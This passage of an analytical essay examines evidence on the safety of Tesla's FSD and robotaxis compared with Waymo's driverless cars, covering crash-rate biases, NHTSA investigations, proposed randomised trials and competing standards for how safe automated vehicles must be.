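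Tesla argues on its website that the tow-away database is the closest match among three federal sources, since most crashes in the broadest one damage only property. This is a fair reason to choose the database, but it doesn't explain why Tesla counted every tow-away crash in it, even though the database identifies the ones in which airbags fired.

Tesla also points out that many crashes are never reported to the police, including an estimated 32% of those with injuries. This makes human drivers look safer than they are, which biases the comparison against Tesla's cars. Crashes that deploy an airbag are probably reported more often.

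Teslas on American roads are also newer, with an average age of 4.1 years compared with 12.8 for all vehicles. An owner who never uses FSD still gets the benefit of a newer car, so this comparison can't show what FSD adds.

Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on in the five seconds before impact. The federal reporting rule uses 30 seconds. If a driver takes over from FSD ten seconds before a crash, Tesla counts it as a manual crash, which makes FSD look better and manual driving look worse. But the longer window can include crashes that the system may have had nothing to do with, since a car at 60 mph travels half a mile in 30 seconds. If Tesla published crash figures for both windows, readers could see how much the choice matters.

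Koopman adds that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends the data, so Tesla may miss some of the worst ones. That would bias any comparison with national records in Tesla's favour. It matters less when Tesla compares its own cars with each other, if crashes destroy the equipment about as often with FSD on as off.

### How road type can create a false benefit

The mix of roads can distort crash rates just as it distorts intervention rates. Suppose cars crash once per million miles on motorways and four times per million miles on city streets, with or without the system.

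| | Miles on motorways | Miles on city streets | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| System on | 90% | 10% | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 |
| Ordinary drivers | 30% | 70% | 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 4 = 3.1 |

The system looks 2.4 times safer than ordinary drivers, although it hasn't prevented a single crash.

Tesla now gives separate crash figures for highway and other driving, and it compares each with a national average that it estimated. Federal sources don't divide crashes this way, so Tesla split the national rate using the pattern among its own manually driven cars. If other drivers' crashes follow a different pattern, both averages are wrong.

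### Tesla's stronger comparison

The dashboard that Tesla prepared for European regulators provides better evidence than the sevenfold claim. It compares FSD with manually driven Teslas that have emergency braking and other active safety features. The results are separated by four types of road and cover January to October 2025 in North America. Tesla says it spent several months checking the data with RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority. The confidence intervals account for chance, but not for differences in the drivers, cars or conditions.

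| Road type | FSD, major collisions per million miles | Manual driving, same measure | Reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 0.118 | 0.213 | 45% (34–54%) |
| Arterial (main road) | 0.144 | 0.459 | 69% (55–78%) |
| Urban collector (busy town street) | 0.383 | 0.760 | 50% (41–57%) |
| Local street | 0.597 | 0.999 | 40% (21–55%) |

In these data, motorways made up 63% of FSD miles and 46% of manual miles. Across all roads, manual driving had 2.5 times as many major collisions per mile as FSD. If you apply FSD's rates to the manual drivers' mix of roads, the ratio falls to 1.9, so most of the difference remains. Koopman also compared driving with the system on and off, using Tesla's November 2025 report, and got a ratio of 1.8, apparently for motorways alone.

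A twofold reduction would still be a major achievement if FSD caused it, but the cars in the two groups differed. The FSD figures include only cars with Hardware 4, a fairly recent version of Tesla's onboard computer and cameras. The manual driving figures cover 25 billion miles in ten months. That is about how far people drive all the Teslas in the US by hand in that time, so the figures must include many older cars.

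Drivers also choose when to use the system. Suppose that 80% of city miles are easy, with two crashes per million miles, and 20% are hard, with 12, for an average of four. A driver who uses FSD for all the easy miles and half of the hard ones will have 3.1 crashes per million miles with it on, or 22% fewer than average, even if FSD has no effect on crashes. A driver who switches it off for every hard mile will have two, or 50% fewer, which is the reduction Tesla reports for urban collectors. Few people would choose so consistently, but the example shows that separating road types doesn't remove the problem, as Tesla acknowledges.

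FSD's major collision rate on urban collector roads fell by 43% between 2024 and 2025, while the rate for manual driving barely changed. Drivers were also using FSD for a larger share of city miles, so they don't seem to have become more selective about when they use it. Newer cars may have contributed, but better software is a likely explanation. On motorways, FSD's rate rose by 17%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

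The European figures are less settled. EVwire reported that Tesla's claimed improvement over manual driving there fell from 5.2 times after 65 million km to 4.1 times after 102 million km. An estimate that changes this much with more driving probably depends on a small number of events.

Koopman argues that Tesla's November report is so flawed that "we can conclude nothing useful" from it about practical safety, and that a fair comparison could show FSD to be either more or less dangerous. That judgment is too harsh for the later dashboard, which makes a very large increase in major collisions unlikely. But the dashboard doesn't show that switching FSD on makes a given trip safer.

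One of Koopman's own comparisons is also weak. He questions Tesla's lower crash rate on highways because the national death rate is higher on rural roads. Both could be true, because many rural roads aren't highways and city crashes can be more frequent but less deadly.

### What American crash reports leave out

Outside researchers can't check Tesla's figures against federal data. Under NHTSA's Standing General Order, manufacturers must report certain crashes, including fatal ones, if a Level 2 system was on within 30 seconds of the impact. They don't have to report how many cars they have on the road or how far those cars drive, according to a letter to NHTSA published by Senator Markey's office (2026). A maker with five times as many crashes as its rival could therefore have a lower crash rate, if its cars drove ten times as many miles.

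The order also leaves out near misses and traffic violations, such as passing a school bus while children get off. NHTSA describes it as an early-warning system for defects, not a way to rank companies. Finding defects doesn't require mileage data, since a few similar crashes may be enough to reveal one.

Redactions make even that harder for outsiders. In the letter, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal say Tesla is the only company that routinely withholds details of these crashes as confidential business information. They asked NHTSA to require companies to report mileage, road type and operating conditions, as well as the data behind any public safety claim. The present system also "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion" of driverless cars, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*.

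News of individual crashes is easy to misread without knowing how many miles were driven. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported on newly public filings. Tesla's customers drive about 1.2 billion miles a month on FSD. At the national death rate that RAND used, that distance would involve about 13 deaths, so three fatal crashes don't show that the system is unusually dangerous. But newer cars on motorways should do better than average and the reports may be incomplete, so the comparison doesn't show that the system is safe.

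### The open investigations of FSD

NHTSA can order a recall if a car has a specific dangerous fault, even if the car has a good overall safety record. It therefore doesn't need to know whether FSD is safer than a human driver on average before it acts.

In October 2025 the agency opened an investigation into FSD's behaviour at traffic signals and its driving on the wrong side of the road. The investigation covered more than 2.8 million cars. It began with 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths, according to Daily Voice's *Tesla Faces New Investigation After Vehicles Run Red Lights* (2025). Some cars had stopped at a red light and then driven through it. Several crashes happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since made a change.

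Investigators are also examining whether drivers had enough warning or time to respond. In late November 2026, Osmonbekov described the investigation as still under way.

The other main investigation concerns poor visibility. NHTSA opened it in October 2024 after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. By March 2026 the investigation covered nine crashes, one of them fatal, and NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis that month. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* explains that this stage follows when investigators find signs of a real and significant safety problem.

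The analysis covers about 3.2 million cars, according to Digital Trends, and examines whether FSD detects when its cameras' visibility is poor and warns the driver in time. It could lead to a recall, but NHTSA does not appear to have announced a result. When Land Line checked the public file, nearly all of the 55 documents were either fully redacted or requests from Tesla for redaction.

Ford, like Tesla, is under scrutiny. In March 2026 the NTSB concluded that drivers' overreliance on Ford's BlueCruise had contributed to two fatal crashes, according to Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026).

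### A fatal crash in New Jersey

On the morning of 22 August 2026, a 2021 Tesla Model Y left Route 55 in Vineland, New Jersey. It crossed the grass median, hit a tree and collided head-on with a Chevrolet SUV, killing the Chevrolet's 68-year-old driver. Tesla listed the car's driver-assistance system as "Verified Engaged" in its report to NHTSA, according to UA.News' *Tesla confirms assistance system before fatal New Jersey crash*, which relayed Electrek's reporting.

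That entry means that Autopilot or FSD was on at some point during the 30 seconds before the crash, but the driver may have taken over before the car left the road. Tesla withheld the description of the crash, the software version and whether the system was designed for that stretch of road. New Jersey State Police were investigating, and no cause appears to be public yet.

A driver's account may not settle who was in control either. In June 2026 a Model 3 drove into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a woman inside. The driver told deputies he had been using an automated driving system. Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy replied that the driver had pressed the accelerator and kept pressing it after the crash. Jacobs reports in *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* that investigators had not verified Elluswamy's claim. Both statements could be true, because a driver can press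 the accelerator while the system is on.

### A study that would answer the question

Cicchino called for research that records when drivers use these systems. Manufacturers have these records and could give independent researchers the data to compare FSD miles with manual miles by the same driver, in the same car, on the same road and in similar weather. The researchers would apply one definition of a crash to both and publish results for the five-second and 30-second windows. Police and insurance records would help them find crashes in which the car was too badly damaged to send data.

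This would be much better than anything now public, but it could still be misleading. Drivers might switch FSD on when they are tired, which would make it look worse than it is, or only when traffic is calm, which would make it look better.

A randomised trial would avoid this problem. Tesla already offers free trials of FSD, and it could invite owners without a subscription to join a study. A random half would get FSD for a year. Researchers would count every crash in both groups, whether FSD was on or off, so they would not need to know who was in control ten seconds before an impact. The result would also include less obvious effects, such as owners driving at night when they would otherwise have stayed at home.

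The trial would have to be large. Suppose each car drives 10,000 miles a year, drivers have one major collision per two million miles of manual driving, and owners use FSD for half their miles. If FSD halves the collision rate when it is on, as Tesla's data suggest, each group would need about 44,000 cars for an 80% chance of detecting the benefit. If it cuts the rate by only 20%, each group would need about 300,000. Tesla has more than three million cars in the United States, so even the larger trial might be possible.

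Tesla could run a smaller experiment to test the new software against the old. It is releasing version 15 in stages, and could choose at random which cars get it first. At February's collision rate, 100,000 cars each driving 25 miles a day on the old version would have about 14 major collisions in a month. If version 15 is 25 times safer, the same number of cars using it would probably have one or none.

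## What have driverless taxi services shown that supervised systems have not?

Even a well-run trial of FSD would measure the car and its driver together. A driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel to correct it, so a critical error will probably cause a crash that the company has to report. Other road users may still swerve out of the way, and some crashes are entirely their fault. Even so, a low crash rate over enough miles is direct evidence that the car can drive by itself.

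Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has the longest public record. According to Waymo's online safety data, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026 in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo compares its crashes with an estimate of how many human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The counts below are calculated from its published rates and percentages. The intervals account for random variation in the number of Waymo crashes, but not for errors in the estimate for human drivers.

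| Crashes that involved | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction (approximate 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79–85%) |
| An airbag firing in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% (77–85%) |
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% (85–99%) |

The improvement varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had. They had seven with pedestrians instead of 93, and nine with cyclists instead of 65. A car waiting at a red light can do little to avoid being hit from behind, and rear-end crashes fell by only about half, from 169 to 88. They now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

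*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo's Kristofer Kusano and colleagues, covered the first 56.7 million of these miles. It found 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than the human benchmark, according to Waymo's summary. The figure is still 96% with almost five times the mileage.

### How Waymo matches the human benchmark

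Waymo's researchers calculate a human crash rate from police-reported crashes and total mileage in the counties where its taxis operate, counting only passenger vehicles and leaving out motorways. In the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta* (2026), Kusano described these restrictions as filters for vehicle type, road and geography. The researchers then weight the human crash rate by where in each city Waymo's cars drive.

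Suppose human drivers have five injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs. If they do 20% of their driving downtown, their average is 2.6. If Waymo does 70% of its driving downtown, the fair benchmark is 4.1. With three crashes per million miles, Waymo would look worse than the city's average driver, although it would be safer than human drivers on the same mix of streets.

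Waymo also raises the human injury rate to account for crashes not reported to police. Without that adjustment, its reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. It makes no such adjustment for airbag or serious-injury crashes, so the human rates for those are probably slightly too low.

The comparison is still imperfect. Waymo can't adjust for time of day, because the public mileage data are annual averages. Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police data don't count untouched vehicles. If a Waymo stopped suddenly and two cars behind it hit each other, the comparison would not count the Waymo.

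### An independent check

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint by IIHS researchers, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. It covers crashes from July 2021 to December 2024, when Waymo drove about 50 million driverless miles. Companies had to report even trivial scrapes to regulators, while human drivers often don't report real crashes to the police. The researchers therefore read the companies' descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered yes or "maybe" for 22% of the 736 crashes across all companies.

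Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. In the table, 1 means the same rate as human drivers and 0.32 means 68% lower.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Rate relative to human drivers (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All police-reportable crashes | 64 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Crashes with a nonfatal injury | 14 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
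| T-bone and angle crashes | 23 | 0.39 (0.26–0.59) |
| Waymo hits another car from behind | 2 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Another car hits a Waymo from behind | 13 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Crashes with a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |

The last two intervals include 1, so those differences could be chance. The poor cyclist figure is based on three crashes, and Waymo's later, larger count shows a clear difference in the opposite direction.

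Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested that police practice may explain much of that gap. For injury crashes, which police are less likely to ignore, Waymo's rate in San Francisco was also 76% lower than the human rate. In Austin, Waymo's overall rate was 3% higher than the human rate, but it had driven too little there for the difference to be meaningful.

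The companies write the crash descriptions themselves, which could bias readers. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a preprint covering every company that files these reports, Jang (2026) used a language model to classify crashes from the descriptions. The recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other party in 26 crashes, but the model's classifications identified only seven of them. Automated cars still compare well with human drivers when judged by the recorded contact points. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle about once for every eight times another vehicle hit them, compared with a one-to-one ratio for human drivers.

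### What the mileage can't settle

Waymo reports 100% fewer serious-injury crashes in both Los Angeles and Atlanta, but the Los Angeles result is stronger evidence. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had about 11 such crashes over the 67 million miles it drove in Los Angeles, so a count of zero is convincing. In Atlanta, they would have had about two over 8.6 million miles, and a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have a 15% chance of having none.

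Waymo doesn't compare deaths separately, because it hasn't driven far enough. At the rate in the IIHS data, human drivers would have been involved in about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) describes two fatal crashes involving Waymos over those miles, one in San Francisco and one in Arizona, and a later one in Dallas. Waymo didn't appear to be at fault in any of them. The difference between two crashes and six is encouraging, but it could still be luck.

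Crash rates also leave out dangerous driving that doesn't end in a crash. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software after its cars drove past stopped school buses. The NTSB is separately investigating a crash in which a Waymo struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries.

Rising crash counts are weaker evidence of a problem. Waymo reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024 and 219 in 2025, but its fleet was growing quickly. According to the Los Angeles Times, Waymo's reported crash rate fell from about 57 per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026. This probably overstates the improvement, because federal regulators raised the damage threshold for reporting crashes in June 2025, and many scrapes now fall below it.

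### Objections to Waymo's figures

Waymo analyses its own safety, which critics can fairly object to, but it publishes the mileage and crash lists behind its results, so outsiders can repeat the calculations. IIHS did its own analysis of the crash reports, though it relied on Waymo for the mileage.

A better objection is that an empty car has nobody in it to injure. In the IIHS sample, 48% of the driverless Waymos in police-reportable crashes had no one inside. Jang compared the share of crashes that caused injury among driverless and human-driven cars, and estimated that empty cars account for about 42% of the difference. Waymo's injury figures therefore make its cars look somewhat safer than they are. The company replies that airbags fire whether or not anyone is in the car, and its airbag crashes are down by the same 82%. Empty seats can't explain that reduction.

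Waymo's cars are also newer than the average car, and a similar age difference distorted Tesla's comparison. Swiss Re, a reinsurer, and Waymo studied insurance claims over 25.3 million miles and included a benchmark for recent models. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than those newer cars, almost as large a difference as against all drivers.

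Some critics think the average human driver is too low a standard, since the average includes people who are drunk or texting. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Its results show that replacing typical driving with Waymo's would prevent crashes in these cities, but not that a Waymo is safer than a sober, attentive driver.

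### The people who help from a distance

Driverless cars still get human help. Waymo's remote staff can send a car suggestions in ambiguous situations, and its software can use or reject them. Waymo told Senator Edward Markey in a February 2026 letter that it had never used remote driving on the road. Staff can move a blocked car forward at up to 2 mph, but Waymo said it had used this tool only in training. UA.News' *Five Tesla robotaxi crashes recorded during remote control*, which relays Electrek's reporting, describes the letter.

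Remote advice could prevent some crashes, such as when the software fails to interpret a road closure, but it is much less likely to help with sudden errors. Failing to detect a cyclist would not trigger a request for advice, and no remote worker is ready to brake. Waymo's record therefore reflects how the software performs with occasional advice, but without the constant human backup that a Level 2 car has.

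Tesla's remote operators can take over the driving. Its reports to NHTSA include five robotaxi crashes under remote control. In July 2025 an operator in Austin drove a car over a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph, and two crashes in August 2026 happened at about 1 mph or less. Tesla doesn't disclose how often its operators take control, so outsiders can't tell how many of its "driverless" miles were driven remotely by a person.

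### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla began its Austin service in June 2025 with a human monitor in the front passenger seat and others watching remotely. In the spring of 2026 it had only about 50 robotaxis in the city, according to city officials' figures cited by Carrier Management, and some still carried monitors. It has since expanded to Dallas and Houston.

Tesla added the Cybercab in September, and a day later NHTSA began checking whether the company had properly certified a car without a steering wheel. Centrum.cz's *Tesla Cybercab nemá volant ani pedály a přesto už jezdí po ulicích* says that Tesla put more than 40 Cybercabs into service, while ABC News' *Feds launch probe into Tesla's deployment of Cybercab vehicles* (2026) says it was deploying about 1,000. The larger number may include cars that were not yet carrying passengers.

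By early 2026 Tesla's Austin robotaxis had been in 14 crashes over 800,000 miles, or one per 57,000 miles. Osmonbekov writes that this was about eight times the average rate for American drivers. That comparison is probably unfair to Tesla in two ways.

It appears to use the national rate of about 1.9 crashes per million miles. But most crashes involve more than one vehicle, and a fleet's record counts each of its vehicles that crashes. By Waymo's calculation, the equivalent national rate is 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Tesla's rate of 17.5 is about five times that.

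The 14 crashes may also include some too minor for a police report. If only 22% were serious enough for one, as in the IIHS sample, Tesla would have had about three such crashes, and its rate would be close to that of human drivers. The true share is probably higher, because Tesla's service began just after regulators raised the reporting threshold. On this evidence, Tesla's crash rate could have been anywhere from roughly average to five times worse.

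Tesla counts driverless miles only from January 2026, so most of the 800,000 miles were presumably driven with a monitor in the car. Those monitors may have prevented other crashes, so even an average crash rate would have been disappointing.

Tesla's newer figures are better. In July, the company claimed more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). By mid-October, it claimed zero injuries in 3.11 million driverless miles, according to *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*, an AutoGuide article written with AI tools.

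At the human rate IIHS found in Austin, 3.11 million miles of driving would involve about four injury crashes, with about a 1% chance of none. If Tesla's count is complete and its streets are no easier than average, its driverless cars probably injure people less often than human drivers do. But a fleet as safe as Waymo's would have a 12% chance of no injury crashes over the same distance, so Tesla hasn't shown that its cars are safer than Waymo's. And 3.11 million miles is far too short to compare serious-injury rates, because human drivers in Austin would be expected to cause less than one serious-injury crash in that distance.

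The streets where Tesla's robotaxis drive may well be easier than average. In the 43 robotaxi reports that NHTSA had received by November, the median speed before the crash was 1 mph and the highest was 29 mph, according to UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight US crashes in two months*. Tesla also chooses which cars run without a monitor and leaves the monitored miles out of its injury claim. Test drivers supervise Cybercabs at higher speeds, but those cars appear in a separate federal file for Level 2 systems. One of them hit a car at 53 mph on a Philadelphia highway in September, and Tesla withheld the description of the crash.

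### From a few cities to every road

Waymo's record shows that a car can drive itself on busy city streets, with nobody watching the road, and crash far less often than human drivers do. Automated driving can therefore be made safe, but the record covers only Waymo's cars in the places where they have driven. Those cities get very little snow, and Waymo hasn't driven enough on motorways to compare its crash rate there with that of human drivers.

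One operator's success doesn't extend to the rest. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, compared early driverless services in San Francisco. Waymo had fewer crashes per mile than human ride-hailing drivers, while GM's Cruise had significantly more. Cruise stopped its driverless service in October 2023, the same month one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had hit.

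A company moving to a new city has to decide how much weight to give its earlier miles. Suppose Waymo opens in a snowy city and has three injury crashes in its first million miles. If all its earlier miles are equally relevant, it should expect about 0.7 injury crashes per million miles there. If snow changes driving so much that the earlier miles should get only 1% of their full weight, it should expect about 1.3. Crash data from warm cities can't show which weight is right.

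Waymo's driverless miles are almost no evidence of how reliable Tesla's FSD is. Waymo's cars use lidar, detailed maps and different software, and the company can keep them off roads they can't handle, whereas a Tesla owner can switch FSD on almost anywhere. Tesla's own robotaxi miles are also limited evidence, because they come from only a few prepared areas.

Several experts who worry about Level 2 are more comfortable with Waymo. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, fears that partial automation will increase distraction, but when IIHS announced its study he said that "on a limited scale, these driverless cars are safer than human drivers". Ten of the traffic-safety researchers who spoke to Reuters objected that Tesla's FSD statistics compare one group of human drivers with another, whereas Waymo's describe cars without drivers.

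Some experts don't trust every robotaxi, and one former Tesla labeler refuses to ride in Tesla's robotaxis. William Riggs, who studies automated vehicles at the University of San Francisco, told the Los Angeles Times that the best systems now crash less than human drivers, but that nobody can yet say the same of the whole industry.

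## How safe must an automated vehicle be, and who decides?

Waymo now has a crash record that outsiders can check, but a new company needs permission to drive before it has one. Somebody therefore has to decide how safe a driverless car must be and what evidence is good enough. The proposed standards differ in strictness and in whether they assess crash rates, the car's behavior, or how thoroughly its maker has looked for faults.

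| Standard | What the company must show | Who supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Better than the average driver | Less harm per mile than human drivers as a whole | Much of the industry, including German carmakers |
| Careful and competent driver | Driving at least as safe as that of a skilled person who pays attention | The British government and the draft UN regulation |
| Several times safer | A large cut in deaths, such as 75–80% | Many people in surveys |
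| No unreasonable risk | No specific danger that it could reasonably have removed | American and EU regulators |
| Safety case | A structured argument, with evidence, that the car is acceptably safe | Some safety engineers and the draft UN regulation |

### Better than the average driver

Engineers call this standard a *positive risk balance*, meaning that automated cars do no more harm than human drivers, and preferably less. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, trace it to a German government ethics commission in 2017 and say German carmakers have since made it their guiding standard. Its appeal is that fewer people die if the average death rate falls.

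But the average for human drivers includes people who drive drunk or far too fast. Suppose, for illustration, that human drivers average 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, and that reckless drivers cover 4% of the miles but account for 40% of the deaths. The rate for reckless drivers is then 0.4 × 1.2 / 0.04 = 12 deaths per 100 million miles, and the rate for everyone else is 0.6 × 1.2 / 0.96 = 0.75. A car with a death rate 25% below average has a rate of 0.90, which is still 20% higher than the rate for drivers who aren't reckless.

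Whether this car saves lives depends on who uses it.

| Who switches to the automated car | Deaths per 100 million miles, all traffic | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.20 | None |
| Everyone | 0.90 | 25% lower |
| Only the reckless drivers | 0.76 | 37% lower |
| Only the other drivers | 1.34 | 12% higher |

A company could truthfully advertise this car as safer than the average driver, even though a careful driver who bought it would be in more danger than if she drove herself.

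The mix of roads can distort this comparison, as it does Tesla's. Koopman and Widen note that in Pennsylvania the death rate per mile is about five times higher on the most dangerous type of road than on the safest. Waymo's researchers adjust for location, but the industry has no clear agreement on how to measure safety meaningfully, according to *Can Automated Vehicles Prove Themselves to Be Safe?* in Issues in Science and Technology.

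### As good as a careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 instead requires authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and requires that their use make British roads safer than they would otherwise be.

Before the Act, the Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, consulted on three possible standards for automated vehicles: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes a crash through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. Everyone who responded wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they agreed on little else, so the commissions recommended leaving the choice to the government.

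In June 2026 the government published its draft principles in *Automated vehicles* (2026). The government argues that a careful and competent driver is better than the average one, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted and people who don't always use the skills they have. In the example above, the careful driver's death rate would be at most about 0.75, rather than 1.2.

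The government considered a standard higher than "careful and competent" driving and decided against it. Nobody had defined one that testers could measure, and it would have gone beyond the draft UN rules and probably delayed the cars. Industry respondents made similar points, though they also benefit from a lower standard. Their complaint about measurement is still fair, since many of the behaviours that people described as better than careful and competent were ones they had also listed as careful and competent.

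The ten draft principles describe behaviour such as obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather and taking care around vulnerable people. They don't include a crash rate because the government reasoned that early trials would be too small to measure one reliably, and that crash figures are available only after a vehicle is on the road. Examiners can test behaviour much earlier, for example by checking whether a car gives cyclists enough room.

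However, an examiner on a short drive is no more likely than any other passenger to see a rare fault. The government also plans to use simulation and track tests, and it must report each year on how the authorised cars perform. It assumes that a car that behaves like a careful and competent driver will be as safe as one. That is plausible, but a car can drive politely for thousands of miles and still fail to recognise an overturned lorry.

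*Five Rules of the Road for Automated Vehicle Success*, an essay in Phil Koopman's newsletter on vehicle safety, also favors a standard of careful and competent driving over a count of crashes. Under that standard, a car that runs a red light would fail even if it hit no one, a violation that a crash rate would miss.

The phrase "careful and competent driver" can be interpreted in many ways. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a stricter reading for its assessments of automated lane keeping, under which such a driver must be good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. Many people who never drive recklessly would not qualify.

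### What the public says it wants

Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu asked 499 residents of Tianjin, China, how much traffic risk they would accept (Insurance Journal, *How Safe Must Driverless Vehicles Be to Be Accepted?*, 2018). Half judged human-driven cars and half judged self-driving ones, rating each death rate they saw as "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" or "fully accept".

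The researchers concluded that self-driving cars would be tolerable if they were four to five times as safe as human drivers, or 75–80% fewer deaths. They proposed cutting today's traffic risk a hundredfold for broad acceptance, to a level similar to that of trains and airliners.

The respondents were a convenience sample from one city, and people find very small risks hard to judge. The death rate that half of them accepted for self-driving cars was 350 times lower than the actual global rate. If that is only four to five times lower than the rate accepted for human-driven cars, the group asked about human driving must have wanted it to be roughly 70 to 90 times safer than it is. Yet people use roads every day at the present level of risk. The answers probably reflect how respondents feel about traffic deaths more than which cars they would refuse to share a road with.

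A British survey in December 2024 used the legal standard as its comparison. Suraci's *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* reports the answers of a representative sample of 1,000 people.

| Safety compared with a careful and competent driver | Willing to use the vehicle |
|---|---|
| Slightly less safe | 3.7% |
| As safe | 36.8% |
| Slightly safer | 56.5% |
| Much safer | About 75% |

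Only about a third of respondents would use a vehicle that just met the legal standard. But someone may decline to ride in a car and still think the government should allow it. Many respondents also misjudged how safe human drivers are. On average, respondents guessed that about 11,400 people had been killed or seriously injured on British roads in 2023, but the official figure was 29,711.

The government commissioned more detailed research on the phrase itself. For the Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026), researchers held six workshops with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk. Drivers and non-drivers attended separate sessions, where they heard from an expert and discussed how an automated car should handle various situations.

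| Is "careful and competent" a reasonable benchmark? | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 37.9% | 72.6% |
| Not sure | 44.8% | 16.7% |
| No | 17.2% | 10.7% |

The sample was small and not nationally representative. Participants also accepted the benchmark only once they understood from the researchers' graph that it was above the level of the average driver. So the rise in support partly reflects how the researchers explained the benchmark.

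People also had different standards of driving in mind. One participant thought that about half of drivers were careful and competent, while others wanted the standard to match the top 5%. The researchers recommended criteria that equate the standard with "the very best drivers", but in its paper the government promises only that the standard is higher than average. Some participants may therefore have approved a stricter standard than the one the government has proposed.

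When the researchers asked participants which evidence they would trust most, 35 chose independent certification or audits, 16 chose real-world crash figures, and only six chose personal or public experience from trials. Participants strongly distrusted information directly from manufacturers. Yet several groups also asked for videos of the cars handling difficult situations, and one group said that "seeing is believing". A video is no better evidence of reliability than a demonstration drive.

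### No unreasonable risk

American and EU regulators generally require that a vehicle pose no *unreasonable risk*. In the United States, according to Koopman and Widen, deciding what is unreasonable means weighing how useful the product is, how many people it endangers, how likely and severe the harm is, and whether a better design was feasible. Britain's general approach to safety requires companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which raises similar questions about cost and benefit.

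This standard suits specific faults, like those NHTSA is investigating in FSD, but it works less well for a car that is mediocre at everything. In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines a city where every car drives like an average 18-year-old. The cars might misjudge hazards and rely too much on quick reactions, so the roads could become more dangerous than they are now, but investigators might never find a specific defect that would justify a recall. He also points out that some ordinary models have worse crash records than others, and regulators don't recall a car for that alone.

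### Safety cases and RAND's three approaches

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim. Suppose a company claims that its car won't hit people on pedestrian crossings at 30 mph. It might argue that the car detects people early enough to stop, and support this with track tests, simulations and road data. An assessor would look for gaps, such as whether the tests included wheelchair users or rain at night, and whether the company has changed the software since then.

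UL 4600, an American technical standard, lists what a safety case for a vehicle without a human supervisor should cover, but it doesn't set an acceptable crash rate. Koopman and Widen want companies to follow UL 4600 and related standards. Other industries follow such standards before selling life-critical products, but American law doesn't require carmakers to. Companies often object that standards stifle innovation. Koopman and Widen answer that these standards require companies to analyze hazards and don't dictate the technology. Koopman led the writing of UL 4600, so he has a stake in its success, but his description of it is accurate.

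The company writes its own safety case, and people who set out to show that a car is safe may collect favourable evidence and overlook the rest. A sceptical assessor can instead assume that the car will kill someone and look for ways that could happen. The assessor still needs some idea of how much risk is acceptable, so a safety case can't replace the other standards.

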